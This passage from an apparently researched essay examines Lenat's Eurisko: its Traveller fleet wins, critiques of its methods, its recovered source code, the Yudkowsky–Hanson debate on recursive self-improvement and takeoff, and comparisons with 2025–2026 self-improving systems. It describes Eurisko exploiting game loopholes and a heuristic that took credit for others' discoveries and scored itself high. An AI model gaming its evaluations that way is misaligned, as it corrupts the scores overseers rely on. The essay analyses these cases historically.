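Lenat's claim that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone is plausible but untested. He reported no run in which he left Eurisko alone for the whole design process, and no attempt to design a fleet himself with only the battle simulator. The runner-up's similar fleet suggests that a person could come close to the winning design without a computer.

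One commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thought that even 40% of the credit was probably too much for Eurisko, because Lenat was trying to promote his software. The commenter suspected that Lenat had won the tournament himself, using the program to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Another pointed out that a game of TCS involves hours of rolling dice and looking up results, so a computer that only did the bookkeeping would let someone play far more games and see what works. He compared this to Risk, where computer versions made it easier to notice how much controlling Australia early helps.

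This could explain a large part of the result, but a simulator only determines which of two fleets wins. Someone or something still has to propose the next fleet. Lenat wrote that Eurisko proposed them, and the dispute is about how far to trust him on that.

Some skeptics have gone further and questioned whether a program was involved at all. The wins show only that Lenat brought good fleets, but there is other evidence that he used Eurisko. The list GDW printed calls the main class of ship "Eurisko," the printed unit for the energy gun dates from a month before the first tournament, and Lenat's old directory at Stanford contains Traveller files. It would be strange to prepare all this for a program that played no part, but none of it shows how much the program contributed.

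### Schmidhuber's objection

Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a broader objection in 1987, that the user supplied much of Eurisko's evaluation. His thesis that year, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, treats every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. The second problem can be split in the same way, so a system should also be able to improve its methods of improvement. Schmidhuber thought that the system must therefore be able to examine and change all its relevant parts, and that some kind of evolutionary pressure must force it to organize itself sensibly.

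Eurisko largely met the first requirement, and Schmidhuber named it and Haase's Cyrano as sources of ideas for his own work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, which he co-wrote, repeats the objection about the second requirement. If the user provides the pressure to improve, the system stops improving when the user stops paying attention.

How well this fits depends on the field:

| Field | How Eurisko rated results during a run | What people did |
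|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Simulated battles | Lenat deleted and rewarded design rules |
| Mathematics | Rules for what makes a concept interesting | People inspected the 200 concepts that Eurisko found interesting |
| Chip design | Comparison with known functions, and the space, time and power a device needed | Lenat and his colleagues changed how they described devices twice, and judged which designs were useful |
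| Heuristics | Records of what each rule led to | Lenat found that H59 was worthless |

The objection is weakest for the fleets, since Lenat wrote the simulator's rules but didn't decide who won each battle. It is strongest for the heuristics, where Eurisko's own ratings put a worthless rule near the top. Eurisko did catch some bad rules without help, such as H12′, but it relied on a person most for judging heuristics, and self-improvement depends on judging them well.

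Schmidhuber had no working alternative at the time. He built a small language that could refer to and extend itself, and put pressure on it to organize itself. He concedes in his thesis that the results showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and that the available computers were far too slow to make them likely. This suggests that automatic evaluation was a hard problem for everyone rather than an oversight of Lenat's, though it doesn't weaken Schmidhuber's criticism of Eurisko.

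### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism of AM

The most detailed criticism of Lenat's methods concerned AM. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984), G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory they embodied, which gave other researchers nothing stable to build on. They used AM as their example because its performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure."

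Ritchie and Hanna had compared Lenat's explanation of how AM worked with the heuristics printed in his thesis, and found places where the two didn't fit together. Lenat saw their criticism well before it was in print, and he drafted a reply in October 1982. It explains several of the problems they had found:

| Problem | Lenat's explanation |
|---|---|
| It was unclear how AM used its "Suggest" rules, which propose new tasks. | When the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold, AM ran all of them. |
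| Some rules applied only "after trying to" do something, but AM seemed to have no way to check this. | AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all again. It kept a detailed record of what it had tried. |
| Some printed rules seemed to lack their first condition. | Lenat left these conditions out because they would have repeated the heading above each group of rules. |
| The thesis mentioned that rules were blended together in the code. | Three printed rules might be one large piece of code. By this count, AM had about 150 rules instead of 243. |

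The usual figure of 243 rules for AM counts them as Lenat wrote them out in English. The program itself had fewer, larger rules. Lenat insisted that AM's control structure was just as he had described it, and wrote that the complicated parts were inside some of the rules.

Ritchie and Hanna also objected to details that the thesis passed over as "hacks." Lenat replied that the word referred to knowledge about writing Interlisp code, not to anything specific to mathematics or to the results he wanted. This answers the suspicion that he had hidden the discoveries in the code. But he also conceded that these obscure parts, which wrote and tested small Lisp programs, were a fundamental source of AM's power. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, but a reader of the finished thesis would have thought that its power came mainly from the heuristics.

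In the draft, Lenat wrote that AM's code "sends shivers down my spine," and that he strongly agreed with the moral of the criticism and only wished his critics had chosen someone else's program. He also argued that the thesis could not have been too sloppy, because they had guessed the right answer to each of their first questions. This is a weak defense, because nobody could know that the guesses were right until Lenat confirmed them.

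Lenat and Brown's "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work" was partly a response to the criticism, and the journal printed it directly after Ritchie and Hanna's article. Lenat and Brown divided the difficulties into four categories, of which miscommunications were the most common and omitted heuristics the most serious. If AM used rules that Lenat hadn't printed, a program rebuilt from his thesis would be weaker. This may be one reason Haase's Cyrano at first fell well short of AM's reported performance.

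Ritchie returned to the subject in *Learning from AM* (1991), observing that very little later work had built on AM despite the attention it received, and that its behavior had been difficult to replicate or extend. Dietterich had already called AM a "methodological failure" in 1987 for its lack of follow-up experiments.

### Does the criticism apply to Eurisko?

Eurisko's printed rules corresponded more closely to what the program ran than AM's did, because Lenat had split its heuristics into small slots. In the 1982 draft, he wrote that researchers had learned from AM and the medical expert system MYCIN to keep rules separate in the code as well as on paper. He also printed several of Eurisko's units as they appeared in the program.

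But Lenat published much less of Eurisko as a whole than of AM. The AM thesis listed the program's heuristics, though some were missing or merged, and included a long record of a run. For Eurisko, he printed a selection of rules and units and summarized most of the results. He never published the formula for Worth, the code of H59 or the contents of the protected code. Ritchie and Hanna could find inconsistencies in AM because Lenat had documented it so thoroughly, but nobody could do the same for Eurisko from the papers alone.

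Lenat thought Eurisko answered a different doubt about AM. AM's heuristics might have seemed general and obvious only because they encoded mathematics that people already knew. He therefore proposed that a discovery program should use the same methods in several fields and make at least a few useful discoveries new to humanity. He judged that Eurisko met this standard and that AM did poorly by it.

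Lenat couldn't have hidden the JMOS cross in Eurisko's rules if neither he nor Gibbons had thought of it. But a new result can still depend on a person's help during the run, and chip design involved a great deal of help. Lenat described Eurisko as becoming less like a pupil and more like a "co-researcher" as it matured. The early sessions were mostly tutorials in which people typed in one concept after another. Later sessions were less frequent and more often involved outside experts, who watched the program work and interacted with it.

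A result's novelty also doesn't show which part of the program produced it. The fleets are the easiest of Eurisko's results to test in this way, because the game's rules and the 1981 list of ships still exist.

### Could ordinary methods have designed the fleet?

*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* proposes a replication, though it is sometimes taken for a report of one. ChrisHallquist, who wrote it, suspected that the win revealed more about TCS than about Eurisko. He reasoned that if fleet design decides most battles, anyone who simulates enough battles should find a winning fleet. He suggested trying this with publicly known methods of machine learning and genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection. If those methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko was special. He asked whether anyone had tried this and whether it would be a good project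 for a novice programmer like him. Commenters offered advice and the list of Lenat's ships, but nobody reported writing or running a program.

Traveller players discussed the same idea in more detail in the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*. One suggested a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best designs in each generation and combines and mutates them to produce new ones. Some of the "genes" would describe the ships and others the arrangement of the battle line, and simulated battles would select the winners. Another player doubted that this would be enough, because software that can't fight well with different kinds of fleet can't identify which mutations are better. He thought the main class of ship might evolve this way, "but hardly the entire fleet."

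The same thread quotes Marc Miller, the designer of Traveller, who said that Lenat had treated the game as a closed, finite system. This fits ChrisHallquist's suspicion, since searching by simulation works best in such systems.

*Looking for High Guard Combat Software* shows how much work a replication would involve. (High Guard is the Traveller rulebook for large warships.) atpollard, who started the thread, wanted to compare weapons and defenses at different technology levels by simulating many battles. Another player had written about 1,300 lines of Lisp that worked out hits and damage, but not the part that set two fleets against each other. The program also did not track power, so a ship with a damaged power plant kept all its agility.

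He thought the hard part was programming the decisions about which enemy to target, which ships to keep in reserve, and whether to save lasers for shooting down missiles. The easy alternative was to line up both fleets and have every ship fire at a random enemy until one side was destroyed.

That version might be good enough to compare armor with agility. But without withdrawal or repairs, Lenat's unhittable ship would count as a small ship with almost no weapons, and a search would probably discard it.

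**Working it out by hand.** A participant in atpollard's thread showed that simple arithmetic gets part of the way to the 1981 fleet. Armor, engines and some other components take up a fixed percentage of a ship, whatever its size. The rest of the ship has to hold the payload, such as a large gun with its power supply. The size of the ship is therefore

size = payload / (1 − share taken up by the percentage components).

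At technology level 12, the bridge takes up 2% of the ship, maximum armor 26%, and maximum agility 41%. For a large meson gun with a payload of about 5,000 tons, this gives:

| Design | Share taken up | Estimated size (tons) | Price of a full design (billions of credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No armor, no agility | 2% | 5,102 | 9.7 |
| Maximum armor | 28% | 6,944 | 12.7 |
| Maximum agility | 43% | 8,772 | 15.7 |
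| Both | 69% | 16,129 | 28.5 |

Armor alone adds about a third to the price and agility alone almost two-thirds, but both together nearly triple it. On a fixed budget, it is therefore better to buy only one, and armor is cheaper. The player concluded that at low technology levels the game comes down to slow, heavily armored rocks throwing nuclear missiles at each other, "like Eurisko."

The formula also helps explain Lenat's drop tanks. Engines and fuel for a jump of three parsecs take up another 34% of the ship, which would enlarge the armored design from about 6,900 tons to about 13,200. Most of that 34% is fuel, so carrying the fuel outside the hull avoids most of the increase.

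The derivation is neat, but the player already knew what Lenat's fleet looked like. He also gave no derivation for his claim that missiles were the best weapon at low levels. His prediction for level 13 and above is a better test, and it was only partly right. He expected cheaper power plants to favor fast ships with moderate armor and huge spinal guns. Lenat's 1982 fleet, designed for level 13, was fast but had almost no armor and no large weapons.

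The 1981 design was also not obvious to everyone who knew the game. In the 1995 exchange by Munn and colleagues, an experienced player named Kenneth Hagler went through the list class by class and couldn't see how the fleet had won. He thought most of the ships were too slow and their weapons too weak, and that the design contradicted what had worked in a campaign he had played. According to Rancke-Madsen, that campaign had changed many of the rules. Another participant, Derek Wildstar, suggested that a smart player, or someone with a lot of computer time, could have designed a fleet specifically to beat Lenat's. Neither tested his opinion in a battle.

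A fair replication would start from the same 20 large ships as Lenat did, use the 1981 rules, and run a simple search for about 10,000 battles. If the search produced armored missile ships, most of Eurisko's contribution to the main class of ship could have come from simulation alone. Finding the unhittable ship and the ship built to kill it would be a harder test. But if the search didn't find them, the cause might be that the simulator handled reserves and repairs badly, so the failure would be weaker evidence for Eurisko than ChrisHallquist supposed.

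### The recovered source code

The other way to check Lenat's account is to run Eurisko. This seemed impossible until 2023, because he had kept the code private and later said he had no copy.

A joke in the AM thesis led to the discovery of the source code. Lenat had named AM's files and told readers, "if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame was discussing this passage online on November 24, 2023, amused that Lenat had been so generous with AM and so protective of his later software. Searching for "AM" had always been hopeless, but searching for the unusual file names led to SAILDART and all of Lenat's Stanford files, which had become public after his death. These included the files for Eurisko and Traveller, though they were less clearly separated than those for AM.

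White_Flame put the AM and Eurisko code on GitHub and had roughly sorted the files by early January 2024. Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a descendant of the Lisp system on Xerox's machines. Medley is maintained by volunteers, including some of its original developers, former users and historians of computing (Sengul 2024). They received Medley's source code from a company called Venue and adapted it to run on modern computers. People could have read Eurisko's code without this work, but running it would have been much harder.

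Anyone can now try the program by following the instructions that seveno4 published with the code. The steps are to install Medley, compile and load a single file, turn on the graphics with the command (Snazzy), and type (Eurisko). A number from 0 to 100 controls how much the program prints. The instructions include no results and nothing about Traveller. The people working on the code reportedly promised to release the Traveller part later.

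Getting Eurisko to run is only the first step, as recent work on other early AI programs shows. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) revived the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. He wrote a new interpreter for its obsolete language, ran code transcribed from a 1963 report, and gave it 23 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. It proved 16, consistent with the original's performance.

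*Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) describes a still closer comparison, involving Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler, a program that wrote short pieces of code from descriptions of what they should do. The recovered version reproduced Simon's published examples exactly, except that it failed to compile a routine called J3 until the researchers removed one of the two descriptions of J3 in its data. Its output then matched the published code. Ritchie and Hanna had to guess at such small differences between program and published account when they studied AM.

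Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Eurisko. The logs from March 1981 would be a good place to start. If the recovered version finds 78 primes and gives the search for perfect squares the same ratings, it is probably close to the version that produced those logs. Lenat's specialization experiment from about the same time could be the next test. An exact match is unlikely because Eurisko limited the time it spent on each task, so on a faster computer it might get further with some tasks and then take a different path.

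Some results will be harder to reproduce. Xerox fixed the bug that made EQUAL slow, so Eurisko can't find it again in a current version of Medley. The work on Traveller and chip design came after the March logs, and Lenat did much of it on Xerox's machines. It is unclear how much of that work he copied back to Stanford, or whether the Traveller files in the archive are enough to design a fleet. The version that won in 1982 and the later chip versions may be lost.

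Even a complete copy would not include the decisions Lenat made each morning, unless he saved them too. But if someone could get the Traveller version to run, they could find out how good a fleet it designs without him by giving it his starting fleet and leaving it alone for 1,300 hours of 1981 machine time.

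## Who cites Eurisko as a precedent for recursive self-improvement, and for what

Nobody appears to have rerun Eurisko's fleet design without Lenat, so the program's reputation still rests on what people have written about it. They have cited it as an example of machine ingenuity, as proof that a program can modify itself, as evidence that self-improvement stalls, and as a warning about evaluators. These uses depend on different facts. For example, the ingenuity of the Traveller fleets doesn't depend on whether Eurisko improved any of its heuristics.

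### From Johnson to Gladwell

In a 1984 article for general readers, Johnson presented Eurisko mainly as a program that gained expertise from experience. He compared its method to genetic evolution and wrote that the program distilled thousands of experiences into "judgmental, almost intuitional, knowledge." He explained that its heuristics could work on one another, but gave only one sentence to the changes it made to its own Lisp code. He described the heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries as an example of the bugs to expect in any program. He did not suggest that Eurisko's improvement might speed up.

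Gladwell (2009) retold the story in a *New Yorker* article about how underdogs win. His main example was a basketball team of twelve-year-old girls who made up for their lack of skill by defending the whole length of the court. He presented Eurisko as another outsider, which "knew nothing but the rule book" and so tried things that experienced wargamers would have rejected. He didn't mention that its heuristics could change one another.

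His version also differs from what Lenat and Johnson had written in the 1980s:

| | Lenat and Johnson | Gladwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main ships in 1981 | Slow, with heavy armor and many small weapons | Small, with powerful weapons and "absolutely no defense and no mobility" |
| Number of ships | 96 | "Astronomical," or a thousand |
| Opponents' ships | About 20, with light armor | Various sizes, all well defended |
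| Lenat's part | Entered the concepts and a starting fleet, reviewed the rules every morning, and claimed 60% of the credit | Gave no advice and didn't steer the program |
| Computing time | 1,300 hours | Ten hours a night for about a month on a hundred computers |

Gladwell says in his own words that Lenat gave no advice, but he quotes Lenat describing the defenseless ships. The older version is more reliable, because most of the ships on the list GDW printed in 1981 are heavily armored. Lenat may have conflated his slow 1981 fleet with his mostly unarmored 1982 fleet. A hundred computers running ten hours a night for 30 nights would total 30,000 hours, about 23 times the figure he gave in 1983.

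Gladwell's version makes a better story about ingenuity, since a program given only the rules arrives at a strategy Lenat called "socially horrifying." Some readers also took it as a lesson about AI safety, that a machine pursues the goal it is given rather than what people want. Both points hold without the defenseless ships, because the unhittable ship and the repair trick were real loopholes that decided the 1981 final.

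The printed fleet supports Lenat's original account of the main ships, so other readers went too far when they concluded from the contradictions that he had made up most of the story. But the contradictions are a good reason not to rely on what he said about Traveller decades later.

### Yudkowsky on what Eurisko achieved

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, brought Eurisko into the debate about an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Yudkowsky was looking for examples of how such a process might start.

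In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, Yudkowsky (1998) described the history of AI as a few big wins among many useless failures. The five wins he named were Eurisko, neural networks, the speech-understanding program Hearsay II, David Marr's theory of vision, and Copycat, a program that made analogies. Two days later, in *Re: Singularity* (1998), he summarized the idea behind Eurisko in one sentence, saying that heuristics that work in any field also work on heuristics and can therefore improve themselves. Lenat had started with a similar hypothesis in 1979.

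A Hacker News commenter called thom recalled years later that people on such mailing lists spoke of Eurisko "in reverent tones." He also remembered a young Yudkowsky saying that Lenat should have seen some chance of a sudden takeoff when he first ran the program. The 1998 messages are consistent with the reverence thom described, but they don't confirm the remark he attributed to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's best-known remark about Eurisko is that it "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built." He wrote this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* on November 25, 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and the two reprinted the post in a 2013 book as the chapter "Recursion, Magic." Some retellings make the remark sound less cautious than it was. Yudkowsky made the claim only to the best of his "inexhaustive knowledge," and he did not compare Eurisko with other self-modifying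 programs.

He ranked Eurisko so highly because its heuristics could modify other heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying. He called it "more recursive than either humans or natural selection." Natural selection produced human brains, but those brains did not then redesign natural selection. People invent better tools and methods, but they can't redesign their own brains.

This is a fair description of the design. In practice the cycle was less closed, because Eurisko never managed to improve its control loop and Lenat removed bad heuristics every morning. Yudkowsky acknowledged the pruning.

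His example of self-improvement is also weaker than it looks. He wrote that Eurisko began with the heuristic of investigating extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. The second heuristic is the "nearly extreme" rule from Traveller. It suited that game's many thresholds, but it isn't necessarily a better general method of discovery than the first.

R26, which produced a better version of itself, is a stronger example. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that the program was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. That worry is reasonable for the fleets and for which heuristics Lenat kept, but it does not apply to the narrower claim that Eurisko could alter its own rules and sometimes improve them.

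### Yudkowsky on why it did not take off

Yudkowsky approached the stall through a simpler case, an optimizing compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose a compiler works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. If it runs out of time before finding every possible improvement, the extra speed lets it find a few more. On the simple assumption that each gain produces a further gain 20% as large, its final speed relative to the original is

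1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

The compiler can keep improving itself forever without becoming more than 25% faster. More generally, let *k* be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is less than 1, the total improvement from an initial gain *g* levels off at *g* / (1 − *k*). If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was on the wrong side of this line because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones. It changed its heuristics either blindly, as evolution does, or by following simple rules. It lacked what he called "insight," the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. The people who built Eurisko were far more intelligent than it was, so after a few improvements it could not take over the work of improving itself.

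A week later, on December 1, he extended the argument to AI in general. If researchers of constant ability improve a system at a steady rate *m*, its ability *y* grows in a straight line:

*y* = *mt*.

If the system does the research itself, its rate of improvement depends on its ability, so

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows as *e*^(*mt*).

Real self-improvement would involve several such loops, with better algorithms producing better knowledge, which produces better algorithms. Yudkowsky argued that progress should then either level off quickly or shoot upward, because a pace people could comfortably follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. His examples of leveling off were the compiler and Eurisko. The rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later discussion of the post, summarized the two outcomes as "flatline, or FOOM," with "foom" imitating the sound of something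 suddenly catching fire.

He had made much the same argument in 1998, when he wrote that each increase in intelligence either yields enough efficiency to sustain the reaction or doesn't. Eurisko therefore illustrated a view he had held for at least ten years.

Although Eurisko stalled, he expected people to push a later AI along in its early stages until it could improve itself enough to keep going. He thought the decisive point would probably come when it understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. More computing power might also be enough. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, where the same process fizzles out in a small pile but becomes a chain reaction in a larger one.

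The equations don't rule out a middle course. With *m* at 0.02 per year, ability doubles about every 35 years. At 0.7 it doubles every year, and at 100 every two and a half days. Diminishing returns can also slow growth without stopping it. For example, if the rate of improvement depends on the square root of ability,

d*y*/d*t* = *m*√*y*,

a system that starts at *y* = 1 follows *y* = (1 + *mt*/2)². It never levels off, but it never explodes either.

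Yudkowsky used equations like these to argue that, of all the speeds at which a system might improve, only a narrow range would seem moderate to people. He did not expect the equations to describe a real AI. One objection in the 2008 discussion was that an early AI would depend on people for ideas and hardware, which would tie it to their pace. Eurisko is a fairly good example of this dependence, since it stopped every 12 hours or so for Lenat to review its work.

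### Hanson on what Lenat learned

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was ignoring the lesson that Lenat drew from Eurisko. He had first said so in 1998, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins in AI and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson added that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood them would be nearly as good as an expert.

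Yudkowsky replied that a big idea can be short and still take years to understand, such as general relativity's idea that gravity is a curvature of space-time. He also said, "Lenat's wrong." He thought Lenat had succeeded in Eurisko with one large insight, then failed in Cyc by relying on many small ones.

In December 2008, Hanson replied to the remark about Eurisko in a post called "I Heart Cyc." He wrote that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take Lenat's own conclusion seriously. Hanson understood that conclusion to be that researchers overrate architecture (the general design of a system) and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little.

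This mattered for the intelligence explosion because, if most of a system's ability comes from millions of separate facts, a clever redesign won't suddenly put it far ahead of everyone else. Hanson had also argued in 1998 that a smarter system's advantage is offset because it will already have made the easiest improvements, and that in human history whole economies have improved together instead of one member getting far ahead of the rest.

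Yudkowsky at first responded only with the titles of five of his earlier posts. He later explained that he didn't think Cyc contained knowledge in the ordinary sense, because a fact is useful only to a mind that has the machinery to use it. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris," "Is-Capital-Of" and "France," but the chimpanzee will not understand that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain, he argued, is far more sophisticated than Cyc's design.

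Hanson proposed a test of his position. If knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge, and AI systems should learn to use Cyc long before they could learn from ordinary writing. This forecast turned out badly, because large language models acquired most of their knowledge from ordinary text. But they needed an enormous amount of text, which supports the more general claim that a capable system has to know a great deal.

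### What one stalled program can show

Eurisko alone can't settle the dispute, because both explanations fit what happened. The program had little knowledge and no deep understanding of its own heuristics, and it stopped finding good new ones. More general knowledge or a better method of inventing heuristics might have helped, but Lenat didn't test either on Eurisko.

The two explanations also overlap, because Yudkowsky defined insight as a kind of abstract knowledge, so he and Hanson agreed that Eurisko lacked knowledge of some sort. They disagreed about whether this knowledge would come from a few powerful ideas or a huge collection of facts, and therefore about how quickly a single system could acquire it.

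Another problem with Yudkowsky's argument is that it allows for almost any result. A takeoff by Eurisko would have fit it as well as the actual flatline does, and only steady improvement over a long period would have counted against it. The flatline is therefore consistent with his view but gives little reason to prefer it to Hanson's.

Even in Yudkowsky's terms, the stall shows only that *k* was below 1 by the end. It doesn't show by how much, and this makes a large difference:

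| *k* | Total improvement from an initial gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Eurisko's design was far from a takeoff if its *k* was 0.1, but if *k* was 0.9, a modest improvement might have raised it above 1. Eurisko's *k* may also have started above 1 and fallen as the program used up the easy changes.

Lenat's results don't provide an estimate of *k*, though his specialization experiment comes closest. With four learned heuristics in place, the run took 9 minutes instead of 34 and found the same number of potentially useful heuristics, two. The search therefore found almost four times as many per minute, but no more in total. Assigning Eurisko a value of *k* would require choosing between these two measures.

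Eurisko stalled, which is evidence that a program needs more than access to its own heuristics to keep improving itself. It doesn't show that self-improvement can't work, or that a smarter Eurisko would have kept improving.

### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Another dispute is about who came first. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, a September note, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that he published the "first concrete RSI algorithms" in his 1987 diploma thesis, when computing cost about 100 million times as much as in 2026. He also observes that AI companies now talk constantly about RSI and that some startups present themselves as RSI companies.

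He describes two methods from the thesis. Meta-evolution applied genetic programming to itself. One level evolved better ways of evolving programs, a level above it evolved better ways of doing that, and so on. The other was a set of learning mechanisms that could refer to themselves and were designed to maximize a reward.

He names as forerunners Good, whose remarks on an intelligence explosion he calls informal and speculative, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote about "metapolicies" in 1967. His account of the 1987 work does not mention Lenat, although the thesis named Eurisko and Haase's Cyrano as sources of ideas. By 1987, Eurisko's heuristics had been modifying one another for at least six years, and Lenat's main paper on the program was four years old.

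Cao and Yang, by contrast, place Eurisko in the earlier history of the field, as does *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the 2026 survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote.

Schmidhuber says "recursive self-improvement" requires both code that can change itself in any computable way and a procedure that keeps only the useful changes. His claim is easier to defend under that definition, because Eurisko met neither requirement. Its rules could not change the protected code, and H59 showed that its scores did not reliably identify useful changes. But the experiments in Schmidhuber's thesis had not produced a working example either.

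Whether Lenat or Schmidhuber came first therefore depends on the criterion. Lenat was earlier with a running program whose rules produced and occasionally improved other rules. Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early general method in which people would not have to judge the results. In the 1990s he developed this further with programs that kept changing how they changed themselves, under a procedure designed to keep increasing their reward per unit of time. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a provably optimal self-improver. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that the Gödel machine involved genuine recursion, but thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber believed.

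Eurisko's unreliable scores are also why it is cited as a warning about evaluators, as in Cao and Yang's paper. Of the four uses, this one depends least on how successful Eurisko was, because even an unsuccessful program can show how a score goes wrong.

### Common errors

Lenat published a technical description of Eurisko in 1983, and the most consequential error is the claim that he never did. The LessWrong page on the program says that "neither code nor technical specifications were released" until his death in 2023, but the picture next to this text shows a Eurisko concept from the 1983 paper, which is subtitled "Program Design and Results." The 38-page paper leaves out important details, but it reproduces several units and explains how the program chooses its tasks.

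According to LessWrong's edit history, the sentence originally said that neither the code nor the specifications had been released. After the code turned up, an editor added the reference to Lenat's death, which made it sound as if the specifications had appeared then too.

The mistake may have begun because the 1983 paper was hard to get. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* mentions it by title and page numbers, but the writer couldn't find a copy to download and, after reading Lenat and Brown's shorter paper, still wondered what the main loop looked like. The 1983 paper describes that loop.

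Several smaller errors also recur:

| Claim | Where it appears | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko became world champion at Traveller | Yudkowsky's 2008 post | Lenat won one of three national tournaments held in the United States in 1981, and another in 1982. |
| The organizers changed the rules a week before the 1982 tournament | LessWrong | Lenat said only that they announced the final rules about a week before, and players could have known some of the changes earlier. |
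| Lenat's code was released at his death | LessWrong | Nobody released it deliberately. White_Flame found it in a public archive in November 2023. |

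## How Eurisko compares with self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026

Whether Eurisko is a precedent depends partly on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Language models can now rewrite the software that runs them. Several surveys from 2026 propose tests for judging such systems, and these tests also work for Eurisko, which dates from 1981.

### Does a change affect the next improvement?

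Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, ask whether a change that a system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A program that finds better and better solutions by a fixed method fails this test. Their examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs under largely fixed rules. A better fleet gave Eurisko a better starting point but didn't change how it designed fleets, whereas the design rules it drew from the battles changed how it designed later ones.

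The answer differs for the four parts of itself that Eurisko tried to change:

| Part | Did kept changes alter later improvements? | What Lenat measured |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Yes. The rule against replacing AND, for example, prevented many later mutations. | With four learned rules, Eurisko found two potentially useful heuristics in 9 minutes instead of 34. |
| Types of slot | Yes. New slots gave heuristics new places to look for conjectures. | In one small trial, Eurisko missed a conjecture without the rule that created the slot. |
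| Lisp code | Yes, but often for the worse. | No figures |
| Control loop | No. Changes to its code always caused bugs. | No figures |

Eurisko did split and merge its agendas, which changed the order of its work. Lenat didn't report whether this led to more discoveries.

When Eurisko removed the check for the edge of the chip grid from its Lisp code, it changed how it evaluated every later device. That change counts as self-improvement if any effect on the process is enough. Niu and colleagues also expect the system to evaluate its changes and keep the successful ones, which Eurisko could not reliably do for its own code.

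### Is the system getting better at improving itself?

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of machines that learn from physical experience, sets a stricter test for the improver, the part of a system that produces the changes. First, what the improver has learned must make it more effective on new problems than its earlier version. Second, when it uses that knowledge to revise itself, the new version must be better than both the old one and a version revised with the knowledge frozen. Without the second requirement, a single lucky gain could be mistaken for recursion.

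Lenat's experiment with the four learned rules resembles the first comparison, but he ran it on the same problem that had produced the rules. He could have come closer by having Eurisko specialize a different heuristic, once with the four rules and once without them. He published nothing like the second comparison.

Acceleration is even harder to show, because each round has to produce a larger gain than the last with the same time and computing power. Lenat ran only two rounds, and would have needed at least a third that started with the best rules from the second.

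*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer comparison on MetaRSI-v1, an AI research system that can revise the policies governing its own updates. From the same starting system and with matched budgets, the revised improver added 7.2 points in the second round, and the unrevised one added 4.9. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, but the gains per round shrank in both cases.

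MetaRSI-v1 therefore got better at improving itself while its progress slowed, presumably because the remaining improvements were harder to find. Eurisko may have stalled for the same reason, even if its new heuristics were better at finding improvements than the old ones.

Another comparison found no clear difference. AIDE² is a system that rewrites a research agent, and its developers tested whether one of the rewritten agents was better at making improvements than the original. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two ended at about 0.780 and 0.782.

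Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that in limited settings, systems can improve how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites another review that found only limited evidence of persistent, compounding gains. Eurisko's failure to accelerate therefore doesn't set it apart from later systems.

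### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a close modern counterpart to Eurisko, and its developers measured much more than Lenat did. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests, because proving that a change is beneficial is impossible in practice for most changes.

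The system consists of coding agents. Each combines a language model with Python code that determines its instructions, its tools and how it approaches a task. An agent can rewrite this code but not the language model. The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a tool for running commands and a file tool that could edit a file only by overwriting all of it.

The main experiments ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each:

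1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier ones.
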